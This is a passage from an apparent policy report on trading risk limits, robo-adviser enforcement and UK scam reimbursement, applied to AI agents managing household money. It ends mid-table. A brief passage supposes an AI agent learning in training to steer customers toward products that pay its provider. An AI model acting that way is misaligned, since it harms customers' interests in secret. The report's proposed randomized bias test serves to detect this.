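The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange or to one of the private trading systems that compete with exchanges. It covers the broker's own trades, small investors' orders, and orders from hedge funds' programs. Brokers had to comply with part of it by July 2011 and the rest by the end of November.

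A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. Its software must reject any order that would take the total over the threshold. The SEC insisted that brokers count orders as soon as they send them, rather than only completed trades as one commenter wanted, because a fast program can run up a large exposure before anyone adds up the trades. A broker may count an order at less than its full value if a sound model shows that the order will probably not be filled. Setting money aside for pending payments follows the same reasoning.

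The SEC also explained how to divide one limit among several exchanges. If a customer has a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 on each. It can't then raise the limit on one exchange, even if the customer has used nothing on the others. Some of the limit may go unused, but the total can't exceed $1 million even if the exchanges share no information.

Brokers must also block orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and orders that seem to be duplicates. In one of the SEC's examples, a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. The order is worth $4,000 either way, so a cap on value would miss the error, but a comparison with the market price would catch it. Duplicates are harder to identify, since a customer may want to place the same order twice. The SEC told brokers to consider the type of customer and how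 that customer usually trades.

Other checks stop customers from trading securities that are off limits to them and keep unauthorized people out of the trading systems. The broker's surveillance staff must also receive an immediate report of each completed trade.

The broker must keep all of these controls under its "direct and exclusive control." It can buy risk software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's staff can change the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the limits would in effect be "policing itself." Some commenters wanted exchanges to do the checking. The SEC let exchanges add checks but left brokers responsible.

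It made one narrow exception, which lets a broker assign certain compliance checks, such as watching for insider trading, to another registered broker that knows the customer better. The two must agree to this in a written contract, and the first broker remains responsible overall. It can't assign the credit thresholds or the checks for mistaken orders to anyone.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed" but lets each broker decide how high to set its limits, because a broker serving small investors needs different settings from one serving high-speed traders. Many of the later cases concern brokers that set these limits badly.

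### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US stock trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's collapse to Power Peg, a feature Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Power Peg had included a counter that stopped the router once the original order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. If anyone switched the feature on after that, the router would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

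In late July 2012, Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to begin on August 1. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled." They sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't review them.

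After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. It received small orders from ordinary investors and kept sending orders to fill them, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the information never reached the router.

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too.

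In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

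Knight did have limits. It rejected orders priced more than 9.5 percent away from the market, but this check didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. Trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

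Knight was adding roughly $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second on average, so a hard limit of $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000.

The failure is strong evidence for hard limits, but it also shows that a legal duty doesn't guarantee them. The last parts of the rule had taken effect eight months earlier. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was less than the rule required. The wording was a drafting error that he didn't notice.

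Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the specific cause but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, less than 3 percent of the $460 million the firm had already lost through the error. The risk of losing that much hadn't made Knight careful, so the risk of the fine was unlikely to do so.

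### Merrill Lynch's ineffective limits

Merrill Lynch applied its limits to its orders but set them so high that they seldom stopped an order. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. A mistaken order for about three months' worth of the stock's ordinary trading could have passed.

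These limits were hard blocks, which nobody could click through. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* reports that for most orders from one large business unit, the thresholds were $250 million and between 5 million and 25 million shares. Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of the thresholds. That may explain why they were so high, because a unit loses business when it blocks a good order, while much of the harm from a bad order falls on people outside the firm who are trading at the time.

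Between late 2012 and mid-2014, mistaken orders from Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times. Shares in Anadarko Petroleum and the software company Qualys each fell 99 percent and recovered within seconds. Another order cut Google's share price by nearly 3 percent in less than a second. An investor with a stop-loss order in one of those stocks could have sold near the lowest price.

Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the market access rule. Fines from exchanges brought the total to $15.5 million, according to Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016). The SEC also found that Merrill had violated the yearly certification requirement in 2013 and 2014.

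After the investigation began, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. If it could still do business with limits 500 times lower, the old ones were probably far higher than its customers needed.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, describes the error in its *Final Notice* (2024). The order form had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million in the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, divided among 349 stocks. Payment software that reads an amount in cents as dollars would make a similar mistake.

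The trader checked the total but looked at only one field, which was supposed to show the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed wasn't working, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader could override. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without reading the whole list. One of them was supposed to stop baskets worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing prices, its warning showed only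 that the total could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that did show the total, about $196 billion.

The table follows the order through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's figures.

| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What the trader intended to sell | not given | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
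| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks rejected any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. But the London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket, so the remaining 291 orders could pass individually even though they totaled $196 billion. The same gap exists when a bank caps each payment an agent makes but not the total. Citigroup's New York desk introduced a hard limit on baskets in 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a similar limit in London would have stopped the entire order.

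The trader had chosen a program that spread the sales over the day, which made the loss much smaller than it could have been. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 percent to 15 percent when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. A 5 percent threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

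Human monitoring didn't help either. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team didn't email about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had found the error and cancelled the order.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, after discounts for settling. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup had fixed most of the weaknesses its own auditors and risk staff identified in those years, but it still had no hard limit on the total value of a London basket.

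### Europe's rule

The UK rules that Citigroup broke come from MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment markets, which has applied since January 2018. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have suitable thresholds and limits and to prevent mistaken orders. As in the United States, firms choose the numbers themselves.

The EU's detailed standards are more specific about the checks than the American rule. They call for price bands, a maximum value and volume for each order, and a limit on how many messages a firm can send to an exchange. A firm must also be able to cancel all of its outstanding orders at once, which Knight needed to do. A firm can override a block on an order only in exceptional circumstances. Its risk staff must verify the decision and a designated person must authorize it, so a trader shouldn't be able to override a block alone. That protection doesn't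 help if the firm has set the important check to give a warning instead of blocking the order.

Enforcement began slowly. The Prudential Regulation Authority's action against Citigroup was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the regulator. It came about six years after the European standards took effect.

### The same faults in 2026

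In the United States, regulators are still finding limits that are too high. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange fined TD Securities $85,000 over failings that lasted from November 2021 to April 2026. The controls at issue were those of the broker Cowen, and most of that period predates its December 2024 merger with TD. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which does not name the firm but appears to describe the same settlement, says that one control allowed orders of up to 500 percent of a stock's average daily volume. The firm later cut the limit to 30 percent.

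A second control accepted prices up to 5 percent away from the market for shares above $50, although the exchange treated a 3 percent difference as a sign of an obvious error and could consider cancelling the trade. Until July 2025, the broker also lacked a proper system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks.

According to FindKnowDo, the predecessor firm settled with four regulators in September 2023 over its volume limit and its reviews of overrides. Most worryingly, it told them that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but it hadn't fixed them. Including a related case, the 2026 fines came to $225,000.

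FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls* describes a broker that couldn't explain how it had chosen its thresholds, some of which looked too high to FINRA. The broker's staff reviewed orders that had triggered soft blocks, but had no written guidance on when to release them. In a Nasdaq case, a broker's system was supposed to pause any order larger than 40 percent of a stock's average daily volume, but a coding error let a large mistaken order through and the stock's price briefly crashed, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock*.

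These faults are common enough that FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a section on the market access rule. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, the report's findings include unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and firms' failure to document why their limits were reasonable.

### Whether the rule made errors rarer

Enforcement cases can't show whether the rule works, because they record only failures. When a broker blocks a bad order, no fine or news story follows. A rise in cases could mean that brokers have become more careless or that regulators are looking harder. By September 2016, the SEC had penalized six firms under the rule, including large, well-funded ones such as Knight, Merrill, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

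The rule outlawed naked access by requiring every order to pass a broker's check before it reaches the market. Its effect on other trading may have been smaller. In 2010, the SEC expected the rule to reduce mistaken trades, but it also thought that many brokers' existing controls would already meet most of the requirements.

Counting sudden crashes before and after 2011 wouldn't settle the question either, because exchanges introduced their own protections at about the same time, and these could explain much of any decline. In June 2010, exchanges began pausing trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves, and in 2013 they began preventing trades outside a moving price band.

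A count of fines can't isolate the difference between a limit and a warning, but Citigroup's error does, because hard and soft blocks applied to the same basket of orders on the same morning. The hard blocks stopped all 58 orders they covered, worth $248 billion, while the trader overrode every soft block. This is a single incident, and a more attentive trader might have cancelled the basket after reading the first few warnings.

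Brokers could supply much better evidence. A regulator could ask each of them how many orders its controls blocked, how many of those were real mistakes, and how many mistaken orders got through. It could then compare brokers with strict and loose limits. The rule already requires brokers to document their yearly reviews, so their files may contain some of this information. Even so, a failure as large as Knight's is so rare that a broker could go years without one under almost any limit.

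### What customers' agents could borrow

The market access rule already applies to an agent's stock orders, because a broker has to send them to the exchange. But the rule exists to protect brokers and markets, and any benefit to the customer is incidental. In the earlier example, a retired teacher's agent puts her $100,000 into one drug company. She has the money, so the order doesn't exceed her credit threshold. If the price is close to the market price and the order isn't a duplicate, the broker has no reason under the rule to stop it.

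Limits that protect a market are also far too large to protect a household. If 10 million of a company's shares trade each day at $50, a limit of 30 percent of daily volume, the level that replaced TD's 500 percent, would allow a single order for $150 million. So a customer's agent needs a separate limit based on what the customer can afford to lose.

The requirement that one firm control the limits applies much better to AI agents. A broker that relies on an outside agent to ask before trading resembles the brokers that relied on customers' assurances about their controls before 2010. Under the SEC's principle, only the bank or broker that carries out the instruction could change the limit, although the customer could still ask for a lower one.

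Exclusive control is harder to arrange when one agent can use several accounts. A shopping agent might have a card from one bank, a checking account at another and a digital wallet, and none of those firms sees the total. The SEC's method for dividing a limit among exchanges would help. A customer who could afford to lose $600 could set a limit of $200 at each firm. This would cap the total without the firms having to share data. It would be inconvenient for a $300 purchase, which would exceed the limit at any one firm, but it would work with banks' existing systems.

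Brokers' record is also a reason to set more specific numbers than the SEC did. Knight was risking its own money and still left its $2 million limit unconnected. A firm whose customers bear the losses has even less reason to get its limits right. If it only had to set "reasonable" limits, it could easily choose a $10,000 daily cap for a family that spends $180 a week on groceries.

A sensible cap is easier to choose for a household than for a broker, because most families' spending is smaller and steadier. A rule could, for example, set the default weekly cap at twice what the customer spent in their highest-spending ordinary week of the past year. For that family, the cap would be $360. The customer could raise it for a holiday, but it should return to the default automatically, because people may fail to lower it, as Citigroup did with its price control.

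Citigroup's 711 warnings are a poor model for approval screens. If a professional trader can dismiss 646 warnings at once, a customer on a phone is unlikely to handle a long list better. This is another reason for a bank to ask only about the few payments that could be ruinous.

Finally, someone has to test the limits by trying to break them. Knight's staff confirmed that their existing controls worked but didn't notice that others were missing. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, when following an order through all of them could have exposed the gaps. Every month, a bank could try to send an oversized payment through the agent's connection to an account the bank owns, and check that its systems refuse it. It could then try twenty small payments that add up to the same amount.

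## What robo-adviser cases show about penalties after the fact

Trading controls mainly protect brokers and markets. Robo-advisers are a closer precedent for an agent that manages a family's money, because their software has had standing authority over ordinary people's savings for more than a decade. The firms owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and since 2018 the SEC has penalized several of them for breaking it. Their record is a good test of whether enforcing existing duties after the fact is enough.

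Once a new client has filled in the online questionnaire, the software chooses a mix of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which typically hold many shares or bonds and trade like a single share. Someone saving for a distant retirement might get mostly stock funds, and someone buying a house in two years mostly bond funds. The software then invests new deposits and rebalances the account without the client approving each trade. Rebalancing means selling some of the funds that have grown beyond their planned percentage of the account and buying more of those that have fallen below it.

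Many robo-advisers also offer tax-loss harvesting. Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $8,000. The software sells the fund and buys a different one that tends to rise and fall with it. The client still has $8,000 invested, but now has a $2,000 loss to set against gains on other investments. At a tax rate of 15 percent, that saves $300 this year. Some of the saving may be temporary, because the new fund's lower purchase price can mean a larger taxable gain later.

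A wash sale happens when a client sells a fund at a loss and buys the same fund, or a substantially identical one, within 30 days of the sale. Under US tax law, the client can't use that loss that year. A robo-adviser can cause a wash sale by accident, for example by selling a fund on Monday to harvest a loss and buying it back on Thursday when it rebalances.

### Promises the software didn't keep

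Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any trade that might cause a wash sale. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found that, from October 2012 to mid-May 2016, nobody had programmed the software to do this. At least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in tax-loss harvesting had wash sales.

The harm was much smaller than that percentage suggests, because wash sales made up about 2.3 percent of the losses Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016. The company said the average client's yearly harvest was 5.67 percent instead of 5.8 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures* (2018). If those are percentages of the portfolio, a client with $50,000 missed about $65 of harvested losses a year, worth roughly $16 in tax at a 25 percent rate. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty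 to the US Treasury, not to clients.

On the same day, the SEC (2018) fined a much smaller firm, Hedgeable, $80,000 for advertising the returns of less than 4 percent of its client accounts, which had done better than average.

Betterment's failures were more varied. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes how the firm began checking each account for losses every other day in January 2016, but kept telling clients that it checked daily. About 25,000 clients lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, or $76 each on average. The firm also failed to tell clients that combining its own portfolio with another manager's could restrict tax-loss harvesting, which cost at least 3,200 accounts about $1 million.

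Two coding errors did more damage per account, costing at least 700 accounts about $1.1 million, or nearly $1,600 each. Both errors switched harvesting off for clients who had switched it on. One lasted from November 2015 to June 2018 and the other from April 2016 to January 2019. Betterment discovered the first because a client asked about it and the second because an outside adviser did. It wrongly concluded that the first had harmed nobody, so it didn't tell the other clients. Its emails about the second mentioned only missed opportunities in 2018, although it knew the error had lasted nearly three years.

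Betterment also couldn't tell the SEC which clients had enabled harvesting at certain times, because it hadn't kept accurate records until October 2017. An agent provider with similar gaps would struggle to show what a customer had authorized. In July 2018, the firm changed its contract to exclude liability for losses from a failure to harvest, and didn't notify existing clients. The SEC treated such unannounced changes as a breach of fiduciary duty.

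Betterment paid the $9 million into a fund for the affected clients. It expected the median payment to be less than $100, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment pays $9 million to settle SEC charges over tax-loss harvesting* (2023). Betterment estimates that harvesting has saved its customers hundreds of millions of dollars in tax, so the failures probably cost clients no more than about 2 percent of that benefit.

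Wahed Invest, which offers portfolios that follow Islamic law, promised to rebalance clients' accounts periodically but didn't, according to the SEC (2022). It also used clients' money to launch its own ETF without first telling them about the conflict of interest. It paid $300,000, and the SEC (2024) charged it again over advertisements, including athletes' paid endorsements that lacked the required disclosures.

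### Choices that made money for the firm

Schwab's case involved the most money, and the software worked as the company intended. Schwab launched Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 and charged no advisory fee for it. It kept a fixed share of each account in cash and deposited that cash at its own bank, which lent the money at higher rates than it paid clients. The law firm Seward & Kissel says that managers set the cash levels in advance to reach minimum revenue targets, and that Schwab had earned almost $46 million from the difference in rates by 2018.

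Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. But its own analysis showed that the cash would reduce their returns under most market conditions, by about as much as an advisory fee would have. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) quotes the agency's enforcement director as saying the cash level "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make."

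How much clients lost depends on what they would otherwise have done with the cash. Schwab's $46 million is a rough measure of the loss if they would have lent the cash at the bank's rates, though few could have. If they would have invested it in the stock market, the loss could be far higher. Clients alleged in a class action that they had missed as much as $500 million in gains, but a federal judge dismissed the case the week before the SEC's settlement, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*. Schwab defended the product after the settlement, saying it had benefited hundreds of thousands of people.

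From September 2019, Ally Invest similarly put 30 percent of each "Cash-Enhanced" account in cash, partly to make up for not charging a fee. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) found that the firm didn't adequately disclose this conflict of interest until August 2025. Ally told clients that the cash was a buffer against risk, and for three years it recommended this account to new robo-advice clients by default.

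The SEC (2021) found that on April 12, 2019, SoFi Wealth sold other companies' ETFs from about 20,000 client accounts and bought two new ETFs that its parent company had just launched. SoFi had a conflict of interest because it wanted the new funds to attract a lot of money on their second day of trading. According to a case summary on JD Supra, the sales left about 75 percent of the clients with taxable capital gains, which cost them more than $1.4 million in total. That is an average of roughly $93 for each client who owed tax.

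SoFi had told clients that its algorithms ignored their individual tax situations, but the SEC still found that it had breached its duty of care by not considering taxes before it traded. If courts and regulators applied the same reasoning to AI agents, a provider with fiduciary duties couldn't escape them just by warning customers about a weakness in its software.

The table lists the seven firms in the order of their first SEC settlement. All of them settled without admitting or denying the findings.

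| Firm and year | Conduct | Period | Accounts affected | Clients' loss | Amount paid | Years from start of conduct to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | False claim to monitor for wash sales | Oct. 2012 to May 2016 | At least 31% of those enrolled | No total given | $250,000 | 6.2 |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | Misleading performance figures | 2016 to Apr. 2017 | Not given | Not given | $80,000 | 2 to 3 |
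| SoFi Wealth, 2021 | Undisclosed conflict over its parent's ETFs | Apr. 2019 | About 20,000 | Over $1.4 million in tax, later repaid | $300,000 | 2.4 |
| Wahed Invest, 2022 | No promised rebalancing, undisclosed conflict | Sept. 2018 to July 2019 | Not given | Not given | $300,000 | 3.4 |
| Schwab, 2022 | Misleading account of cash levels | Mar. 2015 to Nov. 2018 | Not given | No total given; Schwab earned about $46 million | $187 million | 7.3 |
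| Betterment, 2023 | False or missing information and coding errors | Nov. 2015 to Apr. 2019 | Over 25,000 | About $4 million in tax benefits | $9 million | 7.4 |
| Ally Invest, 2026 | Undisclosed conflict over cash levels | Sept. 2019 to Aug. 2025 | Not given; about 80,000 clients in all | None found | $500,000 | 6.5 |

### Years before a penalty

All seven cases rest mainly on false or missing disclosure. Where the loss per client is known or can be estimated, thousands of clients usually lost a small amount each. None of the cases involves a client who suddenly lost their savings.

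In the median case, the order came about six years after the conduct began. Schwab's clients received their checks around January 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schwab Sends Settlement Checks to Robo-Advisor Clients* (2023), nearly eight years after the product launched. By contrast, when a customer disputes a bank transfer under Regulation E, the bank generally has to finish investigating within ten business days or provisionally return the money while it keeps investigating. A family can wait six years to recover $76, but if it has lost $100,000, it may need the money for next month's rent.

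Slow investigations explain only part of the delay. In the four longest cases, the conduct itself lasted three to six years, largely because clients couldn't see it. Few clients would notice that software had failed to harvest a loss. The harm was easier to see when SoFi's clients faced tax on sales they hadn't requested. SoFi refunded the cost about five months later, according to InvestmentNews' *SoFi refunds investors for tax hit caused by proprietary ETFs* (2019). The SEC had started investigating by the time SoFi paid.

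If an AI agent emptied a customer's account, the customer would notice at once, so regulators might hear about it sooner than they heard about Betterment's coding errors. But the SEC would still have to investigate, and its penalties don't always go to the people who lost money. The penalties Ally and Wealthfront paid went to the Treasury.

Penalties can also protect customers by discouraging other firms from doing the same thing. Schwab paid about four times what it had earned from the cash, and 15 times what Merrill Lynch paid the SEC over its trading limits. By Shavell's logic, a firm expecting to pay four times its gain would be better off complying if it thought the chance of a penalty was above one in four. The delay weakens this effect. If the firm could invest its gain at 5 percent for five years before paying, the chance would have to be nearly one in three.

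Even Schwab's penalty seems to have had a limited effect. Ally kept its conflict undisclosed for another three years after the Schwab settlement, which concerned the same practice at a much larger competitor. Ally's own penalty was small enough that it may not discourage others. If a quarter of the firm's $1.4 billion in client assets had been in these accounts, the accounts would have held about $100 million in cash. A profit of 0.1 percent a year on that cash would have exceeded $500,000 over the six years.

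### Why no client in these cases was ruined

One explanation is that legal duties worked. A firm that must act in its clients' interests would find it hard to justify putting a retiree's savings into risky options, so its lawyers may have kept such investments out of the product from the start. SEC staff also examine advisers without waiting for complaints, and examinations contributed to the Schwab and Wahed cases. If this explanation is right, AI agents could be fairly safe under the same duties.

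The other explanation is that the products were unlikely to cause disastrous losses. The software bought funds from a short list according to fixed rules. Ally's accounts, for example, typically hold fewer than ten ETFs, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits robo-advisor Ally Invest with $500K fine over cash allocation conflict* (2026). The retired teacher lost $70,000 of her $100,000 when shares in the single drug company her agent had chosen fell 70 percent. If she had held a fund that divided the money equally among 500 companies, the same fall in one of them would have cost her $140.

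The second explanation fits the cases better, because the firms did break their duties and the losses still stayed small. Betterment's coding errors went unnoticed for years, but they could only make it miss sales that would have saved clients tax. SoFi replaced one set of funds with another in 20,000 accounts in a day for its own benefit, and the clients who owed tax as a result lost an average of about $93 each. If SoFi had instead moved the money into one company's shares and they had fallen 70 percent, a client with $10,000 in the fund it sold would have lost $7,000.

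Human advisers have the same fiduciary duty as robo-advisers but often much more freedom. Bernard Madoff's firm registered with the SEC as an investment adviser in 2006, and his clients still lost billions of dollars when his fraud collapsed two years later. His case involved theft rather than a software error, but it shows that the duty alone doesn't prevent ruin when an adviser controls where the money goes.

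However, the cases don't prove that duties were useless. They mostly concern disclosure, and the duty to give suitable advice may be why the firms chose diversified funds. Those funds still carried market risk. When US stocks fell by about a third in early 2020, a client who held only stock funds would have lost about that much for a time, even if the software worked perfectly.

A customer could place similar restrictions on an AI agent by limiting it to a list of diversified funds and preventing it from borrowing or sending money to anyone else. The robo-advisers' record would then be fairly reassuring about the agent's mistakes, but we can infer much less from it about an agent that can trade options, as Robinhood's now can, or pay strangers.

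### Losses that enforcement records miss

The SEC's staff choose which firms to examine and which violations to pursue, so its cases don't cover every loss. In November 2021, the agency reported that nearly every robo-adviser it had examined was falling short on its compliance duties, according to InvestmentNews. Only a few of those firms faced penalties, so the table greatly understates how common violations were.

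Ruinous losses could have occurred without appearing in these SEC orders. A client who lost everything through a software error might go to private arbitration, or accept a settlement and agree not to discuss it. The SEC might never bring a case unless the firm had also misled clients or neglected its controls. The absence of ruinous losses from these orders is therefore weaker evidence than their absence from a complete record of clients' losses would be.

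Such a record could be very informative. Betterment said in 2023 that it served nearly 800,000 customers. If it could confirm that no customer had lost most of their savings through a software error in a year, and such errors struck customers independently, each customer's yearly risk would probably be below about one in 270,000. But a fault in shared software could affect all customers at once, as SoFi's decision affected 20,000 accounts, and one year without such losses would be weak evidence that this risk is low.

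Future enforcement figures may be even harder to interpret. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September (SEC, 2026), but American Banker's *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions* cites research showing that enforcement has slowed significantly during the second Trump administration. A small number of cases about AI agents would therefore be poor evidence that the agents are safe.

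The law firm Stradley Ronon notes in *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* that all but one of the SEC's fiduciary cases under its current chair, Paul Atkins, rest on the duty to disclose conflicts. If an AI agent put a client's savings into one risky stock, the question would instead be whether the firm took enough care.

### When an agent's provider profits from its choices

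No spending limit would have blocked Schwab's cash levels, because the money stayed in the client's name, nobody hijacked the software, and each trade followed Schwab's rules. The conflict of interest lay in the cash level, which managers had chosen before the software made any trades. Clients could see how much cash they held, but not that Schwab had set the amount to meet a revenue target.

The provider of an AI agent could profit in the same way. Suppose a bank pays the provider a commission, so the agent keeps a customer's spare $10,000 in an account there that pays 1 percent, when a similar account elsewhere pays 4 percent. The customer earns $300 a year less and may never notice. A bank that builds its own agent, as JPMorgan is doing with Smart Cash, has a similar incentive to keep deposits for itself.

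The bias could also be harder to find than Schwab's. An examiner can look up a robo-adviser's cash level. An AI agent might favor a product because of a line in its instructions, the examples its developer trained it on, or the order in which a search tool lists the options. If the developer rewarded the agent during training for choices that raised revenue, the agent could learn to favor profitable products without the developer intending it or anyone telling it to.

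Disclosure is only a partial remedy. The SEC didn't require Ally to change its product, and the accounts still hold about 30 percent in cash. Ally now discloses that it had an incentive to set the cash level higher than it otherwise would, but clients still have to work out what the cash costs them. On a $20,000 account, 30 percent is $6,000. If that cash earns two percentage points less than it could in another safe account, the client loses $120 a year, the same as a fee of 0.6 percent on the whole account. A provider could make the comparison much easier by stating the yearly loss in dollars.

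A provider could instead agree to take no payment from the companies whose products its agent chooses, and charge customers a visible fee. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though some customers would prefer an agent with no fee even if it cost them more in the end.

Regulators could also test agents directly, which is easier with software than with human advisers. An agent's provider would first have to tell them which products pay it. They could then offer the agent two funds that are identical except that one pays the provider, swap their names and order at random, and repeat the choice 1,000 times. An unbiased agent would pick the fund that pays the provider about 500 times. If it picked that fund 600 times, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The test would reveal the bias without showing whether anyone intended it.

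## Whether reimbursement reduces losses and could survive a mass failure

Clients of robo-advisers often waited years for compensation, and some never got any. The UK requires much faster repayment for a different problem, authorised push payment fraud. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms there have had to repay most victims within days, even if the firm did nothing wrong. The scheme wasn't designed for AI agents, but it is the best test so far of whether firms prevent more losses when they have to pay for them.

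### How the UK scheme works

In a typical case, a criminal phones a customer, pretends to work for the bank and persuades them to move £8,000 to a "safe" account. Many banks already repaid some of these losses under a voluntary code. In 2023, the code's members repaid 68 percent of the money their customers lost, while other firms, excluding one bank with its own guarantee, repaid 17 percent. These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned.

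The PSR's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the mandatory reimbursement rules. They cover only payments from one UK account to another through Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer network, or CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. The victim must be a person, a very small business or a charity, and a criminal must have deceived them about whom they were paying or why. The rules exclude most payments between a customer's own accounts and disputes with a genuine seller.

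The customer who lost £8,000 reports it to their own bank, which alone decides the claim. The bank normally has five business days to pay. It can pause this period while it waits for information, but it must decide by the 35th business day. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, so the customer gets at least £7,900. The bank can then collect half of what it paid (£3,950 of £7,900) from the firm that held the criminal's account. Under the voluntary code, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so they had little financial reason to look for criminals among their own customers.

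A firm must repay at most £85,000 per claim, and it can reject claims that arrive more than 13 months after the last payment. It can also refuse to repay a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning that the payment was probably a scam. The firm has to prove the negligence, and its terms of service can't shift that burden to the customer. If a customer's circumstances made them especially vulnerable to the scam, the firm can't use the negligence exception or deduct an excess from the repayment.

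### What happened to losses

Frontier compared the scheme's first year with April to December 2023, before firms knew the final rules. After adjusting for seasonal differences, it found that the value of scams over Faster Payments fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The table gives its other main results.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
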